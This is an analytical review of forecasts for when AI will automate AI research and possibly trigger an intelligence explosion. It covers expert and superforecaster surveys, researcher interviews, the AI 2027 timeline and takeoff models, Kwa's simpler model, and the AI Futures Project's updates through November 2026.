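Panellists expected much faster progress on narrower measures. The median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI would have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Even these dates look late. During the survey, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would pass eight hours in early 2027. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a forecaster can consistently expect both fast gains of this kind and late AGI by doubting that benchmark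 results are good evidence of performance on real work.

### What LEAP asked about AI research

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI R&D. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover possible signs that AI is taking over the work of researchers, such as scores on hard programming problems, hiring at technology companies and the value of AI companies per employee. They give no date by which AI would take over that work.

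The programming forecast failed almost at once. On the hard section of a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and a comment on the institute's post notes that other models had already solved three of the 15 between them. AI's ability therefore improved less than the scores suggest. But the experts were forecasting the score, and they had expected it to take five years to reach 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much faster progress than the median expert, with a score of at least 60% by 2030.

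The business forecasts are harder to connect to automation. The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. A rise of about 40% in five years doesn't suggest that the typical expert expected these companies to replace most of their staff with AI. But value per employee could also rise this little if a company automated its research and kept its researchers to supervise more projects, or if its share price fell for unrelated reasons. Experts also expected people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some attributed the decline to AI and others to the state of the economy.

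A forecast with a much later deadline also underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median estimate of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Live Science reported in September 2026, less than a year after the forecast appeared, that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved one of them in 88 hours. Mathematics has clear rules for what counts as a solution, so progress there may be faster than in choosing research directions. Still, both this forecast and the programming one concern skills that AI research uses.

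### Why the panel's dates are later than the markets'

In March 2026 Manifold's traders put the chance that AI would be better than the average AI researcher before 2030 at 60%. The LEAP experts' medians imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Much of this gap arises because LEAP's milestone is broader. Manifold's question requires success in one branch of AI research, while LEAP's requires it in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the hardest occupation determines the date. An AI that had taken over AI research but was worse at therapy than good psychotherapists would not meet LEAP's milestone.

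Breadth would matter less if automated research quickly led to an intelligence explosion, because AI could then soon master the remaining occupations. Someone who expects automated research around 2030 and AGI around 2050 must think that automating research will speed up AI progress only a little, or that something else will hold AI back for a long time. The 2023 survey suggests that many AI researchers expect a slow transition.

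The other conditions in LEAP's question also make the date later. The system has to be on sale, so a model that a company uses only for its own research does not count. It also has to meet the cost limit, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. Kalshi's contract on AGI requires only a statement from OpenAI, which has an interest in making one. In April 2026, the contract was priced at 44% for an announcement before 2030.

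But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. LEAP left out physical work and asked after two and a half more years of rapid progress, yet its median was later than that of the 2023 survey, which asked about every task, including physical ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, also find large disagreements even between people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

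Differences between the respondents probably explain part of the remaining gap. People who trade on questions about self-improvement have chosen to think about it, whereas LEAP recruits economists and policy researchers who may seldom do so. Few LEAP experts work at the companies that build the most capable models. When the panel began, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. However, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts in the first three waves, so an interest in AI forecasting may matter more than a person's field.

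A single median date also does not show how unsure the panellists are. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer.

### The misreported LEAP question

LEAP's first report misstated one of its most quoted results. It originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The pseudonymous writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, when offered a choice of slow, moderate and rapid.

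The share of a panel that an expert predicts will choose "rapid progress" can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. If an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, the expert should predict a share of 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 15%, or about 31%. An expert with the same view of the panel who predicted a 23% share would be giving rapid progress only about an 11% chance.

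This can't be used to correct the published figure, because nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. The descriptions of the three scenarios were more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted to giving the probability of rapid progress instead. titotal thinks many others did the same.

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question's design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also said the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts that the error affects one of 18 questions, but replies that few of the others concern AI progress as a whole. The proposed remedy is to ask people directly for the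 probability of rapid progress, and separately how they expect the panel to vote.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. A panellist who expected less than that had no suitable option, and the choice of scenarios may have made fast progress seem more normal.

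The AGI question in the eighth wave also relies on the panel's judgement, but it asks for a probability. The 80% is the chance that, before 2100, most panellists will say AGI exists. An expert who thinks the panel will be slow to recognise AGI should give a lower figure than their own probability that it will exist by then.

### METR's pilot study of acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much faster AI research would go if AI did it, a question not covered by the surveys above. They chose experts with experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a related field, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR acknowledges that these experts do not represent AI experts in general.

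The study measures progress in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. To compare two models, forecasters imagine giving a team the algorithms that existed when the older model was built, and about three months to adapt them to more computing power. The increase in effective compute is how many times the older model's computing power the team would need to match the newer model's performance. For example, if the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, the increase is fourfold.

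Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is the study's definition of a threefold acceleration. Because growth compounds, the yearly growth factor would have to be cubed rather than tripled. If effective compute had grown tenfold each year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year during the two-year period.

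The definition counts acceleration from any cause, including higher spending on chips. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in computing power was unlikely and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. Without a large acceleration in computing power, software progress must become more than three times as fast to make total progress three times as fast. If hardware contributed half of the old growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and continues at its old pace, software progress must become five times as fast.

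The deadline is also tight. The last possible period is 2027 and 2028, so if progress in 2027 runs at the 2018–2024 rate, 2028 has to bring five years' worth of progress at that rate. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI progress as a whole ran at twice the 2018–2024 rate throughout 2027, it would need to run at four times that rate in 2028.

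The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

If one superforecaster held both median views, an 8% chance of acceleration overall and an 18% chance given the month-long result, they could have thought that result at most 44% likely (8/18). A higher probability would by itself push the overall chance of acceleration above 8%. The experts' median barely moved, which could mean that they already expected AI to succeed at such projects or that they did not think success would change much. Individual experts' forecasts could also have changed a lot in opposite directions, since the median of eight answers depends only on the middle two.

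Neither group found success on shorter tasks convincing. Many participants expected AI to beat human experts by 2027 on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks that take about a day, so a high score would give them little new information. One participant wrote that the benchmark did not seem to measure novelty and open-ended planning. Another expected companies to train their models to do well on this sort of test, even if unintentionally.

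The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These superforecasters may have doubted the panel's judgement or thought that a shortage of something else, such as chips, would still slow research.

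### Where the two groups disagreed most

The gap of 12 percentage points on acceleration shrank to 2.5 when participants assumed that AI would succeed at month-long projects. Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about how acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, covering disasters on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' median forecasts were below 0.5% for all four, while the experts' were above 18%.

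Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the estimates remained far apart. If both estimates doubled, for example, the superforecasters' would rise from 0.5% to 1% and the experts' from 18% to 36%.

In their written reasons, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. Superforecasters were divided on whether such an acceleration would mean AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to prevent them.

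The pilot had so few participants that a few different answers could have changed the medians substantially. On some questions, answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The pilot is better evidence of why people disagree than of how likely acceleration is.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress or more harm than experts do. In LEAP, they gave slightly earlier dates for AGI and an eight-hour horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major harmful event driven by AI by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. An event counts as major if it kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than for the pilot's extreme events. The pilot's experts also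 included people who specialise in forecasting AI progress, while LEAP's come from a much wider range of fields.

Past accuracy gives no reason to prefer either side's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute had also found that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks. If forecasters are making the same error about research automation, both of the pilot's medians could be too low.

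### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the participants worked at the companies with the most capable models, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

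That 80% is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited took part. The team found many of the invitees through papers or workshops on related subjects and others through recommendations, which favours people who already think about self-improvement. The team did look for people who disagreed, and two participants clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement in AI.

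Most participants expected AI to become very good at programming and then gradually take over more of the research. They disagreed about the later steps. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out experiments from coming up with good ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

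Participants explained the split differently. Company researchers pointed to their first-hand experience of progress and of sceptical arguments that had turned out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a person's reputation. Some participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Company researchers may therefore be both better informed and more biased, and interviews can't separate the two effects.

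Few of the views included dates. One company researcher assumed for planning purposes that time horizons would double every four months, and thought a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away. At that rate, it would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. A doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could produce ideas that change the whole field, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years.

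Opinions also differed on whether the public would see such systems. In their summary, Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of chips, which a company could use for its own research instead of serving customers. Those who expected a release pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. If companies do keep these models to themselves, LEAP's AGI milestone, which requires the system to be on sale, might not be met until years after AI has automated research.

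Participants were also divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. A forecasting researcher objected that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. People who write forecasting questions face the same difficulty. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated.

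## Quantitative models of when automation arrives

A quantitative model sets out the steps behind a forecast, which are usually missing from surveys and interviews that record only people's conclusions. Its builders pick something they can measure, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what level of it would mean that AI had automated research. Anyone who disagrees with one of the numbers can change it and see how much the forecast date moves.

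One very simple model extrapolates revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to automated research. More elaborate models also depend on uncertain assumptions about whether a trend will continue and what level is enough for automation.

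Older models used the human brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much it would take to train something comparable to a brain, and reached a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. A later model by Tom Davidson, which also accounted for AI's help with research, originally put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

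### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when the scenario's first milestone will arrive. The milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its research engineers, using 5% of the company's computing power.

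Their simpler method extends the trend in time horizons. It starts from the 15-minute 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and assumes the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. The forecaster then chooses how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks, but he required ten years on METR's test tasks because they are tidier than real work.

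At 2,000 working hours per year, the horizon has to double about 10 times to reach 1.5 months and about 16 times to reach ten years. The table shows when it would reach each length, counting from March 2025, if doublings keep taking 4.5 months or if each one takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doublings constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
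|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | August 2027 | December 2028 | Early 2031 |
| Ten years | April 2028 | April 2031 | Early 2039 |

Lifland gave the three columns probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. Doublings may get shorter because someone who can do a one-month project probably needs little extra skill for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may be a bigger step. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 and the choice of threshold hardly matters.

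The full model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than the public does. It also assumes that AI speeds up research in the meantime, which makes the forecast dates considerably earlier.

The second method starts with RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that Google also used for its safety ratings. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, and the curve reaches roughly the level of the best human experts in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to the project, made its own estimates. The table gives the medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

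| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to a leading AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 14.7 |
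| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected long tasks to be easier than Lifland did, but almost everything else to be harder. More than a third of the difference between the two sums comes from work without ready-made tests. AI companies can cheaply train a model on tasks that a program can grade, so the difficulty of this work depends on how well that training carries over to it.

Each forecaster then made an overall judgement that allowed for things outside the models.

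| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and remaining gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 80% range of overall judgement | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than all three overall medians. Lifland said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing. In the model results, 2027 was also one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a later median because the chance of a very late arrival is spread thinly over many decades.

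In May 2025, Lifland revised the models after feedback, which moved his April medians from 2027 to 2029 for the first method and from 2028 to 2030 for the second. The team later found that the code overestimated how much AI speeds up research. In one example, research halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

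### From the coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated what would follow if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and the company got no more computing power for training. For each step, they estimated how long people would need to make the same progress without AI, then divided that time by a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster software improves with AI than without it.

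| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median date | Time people alone would need for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | July 2027 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | April 2028 | – |

Four years of human work would take about ten months at five times the normal speed and two months at 25 times. The speed rises from five to 25 times normal during this step as the AI improves, and the simulated median for the step is about four months. The later steps are much harder for people, but the AI doing them is also much faster.

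Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. They put the multiplier at only 5 because a company would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The higher multipliers have less evidence behind them. The one for the superhuman AI researcher is based mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The time humans would need to get from the second-to-last milestone to the last is also very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years. The range for superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the median of April 2028 is not very informative by itself.

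FutureSearch published its disagreements with the AI 2027 scenario on the day the scenario came out, in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025). Schwarz and colleagues expected everything to come much later, even if events took the same course. Real-world experiments can take weeks or months, and good researchers know a great deal about their organisation and colleagues that an AI would have to learn. They also doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, since OpenAI was then talking more about consumer revenue. If progress is slower than in the scenario, governments also have more time to intervene.

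The commercial objection is somewhat weaker now that leading companies openly aim to automate their research. The objection about experiments is harder for outsiders to answer, because it depends on how companies use their chips. The AI 2027 team partly accepted this second objection when they rebuilt their model.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines the two forecasts in one simulation with three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the date when the automated coder arrives still depends mainly on METR's time horizons. In the second, AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research. The time horizon now grows with effective compute rather than calendar time, so slower growth in chips or staff delays the automated coder, and help from AI brings it forward.

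With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project breaks down this five-year shift as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
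| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

The old model also had a version with a constant doubling time, which gave a date of September 2028. Compared with that version, the delay is a little over three years.

Much of the largest item comes from an oversight about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In reality, easy improvements run out, and later ones take more work.

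They say these corrections changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did. This is a reason to be cautious about every date in this literature, because a better model can move a forecast by five years even when nothing in the world has changed, and the next improvement could move it as far in either direction.

The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he might not have found and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, which was late 2029 with his parameters, although his intuition was that automation would come sooner.

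The most important parameter is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before, as in the three columns of the first table. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing it could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a constant one, his date moved five years later, to 2034. A constant trend with the shorter doubling time of recent models, about four months, gave 2030. METR's data can't show which trend is right, because the curves look almost the same until horizons are too long for METR to measure reliably.

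### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa responded in February 2026 with a model that does not use time horizons at all and has 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes it with two equations. The first gives the speed at which software improves:

rate of change of *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β).

The second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

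*f* = 1/(1 + (*E*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Efficiency of AI software | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| *C* | Computing power | Growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| *L* | Human researchers | Doubling every year until 2029, then growing 10% a year |
| *f* | Share of tasks that AI can do | 25–50% in January 2026 |
| *E* | Effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks | Follows from today's *f* |
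| *v* | How quickly more effective compute leads to more automation | 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| α, ζ | How much extra labour and extra computing power add to research | α + ζ between 0.8 and 1, of which α is 12–35% |
| β | How quickly further software improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |

The term *L*/(1 − *f*) is another use of Amdahl's law. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does three quarters of the tasks, four times as many people are available for each remaining task. Effective compute is *C* × *S*, and as it grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

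The date can be roughly estimated from the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, at which AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/*v* is 2.85. For *f* to reach 99%, effective compute must then grow about two-million-fold. It was growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so this would take about 5.7 years at that pace, until autumn 2031. In the full simulations, where the growth rates change over time, the median is in 2032.

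If 1/*v* is 1.5, effective compute has to grow only about 2,100-fold, which takes three years. This parameter and β have the largest effect on the date. In Kwa's simulations, the median stays before 2036 unless 1/*v* is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 puts it in 2034. The split between labour and computing power has little effect because both are growing quickly. This matters because the rule of thumb that Kwa later borrowed from Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55, well outside the range used here.

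Kwa assumed that ability has no accelerating trend, that AI never automates everything, and that researchers can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another. These assumptions delay automation, but AI software still becomes at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035 in most simulations. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

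This is stronger than the evidence for the parameters. Kwa calls them educated guesses and spent about 15 hours building and writing up the model. Nobody can test the model on earlier data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The value of *v* is especially uncertain because estimating it requires measuring the automated share several times as AI improves, and companies published few such figures before 2026. Using fewer parameters makes it easier to see what the date depends on, but does not make their values more certain.

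### When feedback becomes an explosion

A date for automation leaves open whether a software intelligence explosion would follow. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than new improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with an equation much like Kwa's, leaving out computing power and data:

rate of change of *A* = *A*^(1 − β) × *R*^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *R* the amount of research labour. A low λ means extra researchers add little, for example because they duplicate each other's work, and a high β means improvements quickly get harder. With full automation and a fixed number of chips, doubling software quality doubles the research labour, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises as software improves if *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is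 below 1, it falls, even though AI does all the research.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of *A* then makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the starting pace takes about five weeks.

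With an *r* of 0.8 and the same β, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than six years. The data don't exclude an *r* of 0.8, which falls within two of the three fields' 90% ranges (0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21). The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to research may have required the extra chips, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true *r* higher.

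A shortage of computing power could prevent a software intelligence explosion even if *r* is above 1. Researchers test ideas in experiments much smaller than the training runs that will use those ideas. If the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that an explosion is impossible. Better algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. The obstacle is much weaker if small experiments are good enough. Time could also be a constraint, since the largest training runs can last three months or more.

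The models disagree about whether feedback alone would keep progress accelerating. In the median case of the December 2025 model, if only research taste improves after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last, though doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. They never get shorter in Kwa's model, where labour per remaining task grows roughly as *S*^*v* as automation nears 100%. With fixed computing power, software then accelerates only if α × *v* is larger than β, but in Kwa's ranges α × *v* is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. The 2032 date therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

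### How AI 2027 did in its first year

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. It rates each prediction by pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means progress was half as fast as in the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the forecast pace.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Computing power was mostly on schedule. Most of the written descriptions were accurate, including the one of coding agents that worked more like employees than assistants.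 The top company's lead was up to two months, instead of the three to nine in the scenario.

Research uplift was well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had originally assumed. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. No one had measured the uplift at either date, so this grade compares one judgement with another.

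The result for time horizons also depends on what progress is compared with. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66% as fast as in a graph the authors had published, which contained an error. The overall figure of 65% comes from averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors did not want to count so heavily.

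The calculation converts a pace of progress into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this takes 49 months, until the middle of 2029, and the takeoff starts in late 2027 instead of at the beginning of the year. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moves the whole takeoff period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that events will follow the same course as in the scenario, only later.

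By August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from their dropping some old predictions from the list, including the benchmarks for mid-2025. Their description of mid-2026 was less successful. In the story, China's government brings the country's AI companies together and gives them priority for chips, but the authors saw no sign of this.

### From time horizons to uplift

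The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept up the recent fast growth in time horizons, so both shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, this subjective change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

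In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to predict the automated coder without time horizons. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses the uplift that AI gives a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1)/(uplift today − 1)).

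Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how changing one of these numbers affects the result.

| Estimate changed | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 required | September 2028 |
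| Uplift today 1.5 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | November 2027 |

Raising the required uplift by more than half delays the forecast date by only about four months. The choice of threshold could move a forecast based on time horizons by more than two years, so uplift is an improvement in this respect. But the forecast now depends on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and the 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overrate the help they get.

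All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for each method and already had dates in mind. They admit this could have influenced them subconsciously, although they tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results. Halstead also thought the model was overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

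### The November 2026 forecast

In the latest update, on 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. AI 2027 has the same speedup happening five months later, so uplift was now ahead of the scenario's schedule, after being behind it in the first grading.

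| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given acceleration this fast only about a 4% chance. Such an unlikely result is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it also suggests that the model was missing something and, having been wrong about 2026, could be wrong about 2027 too.

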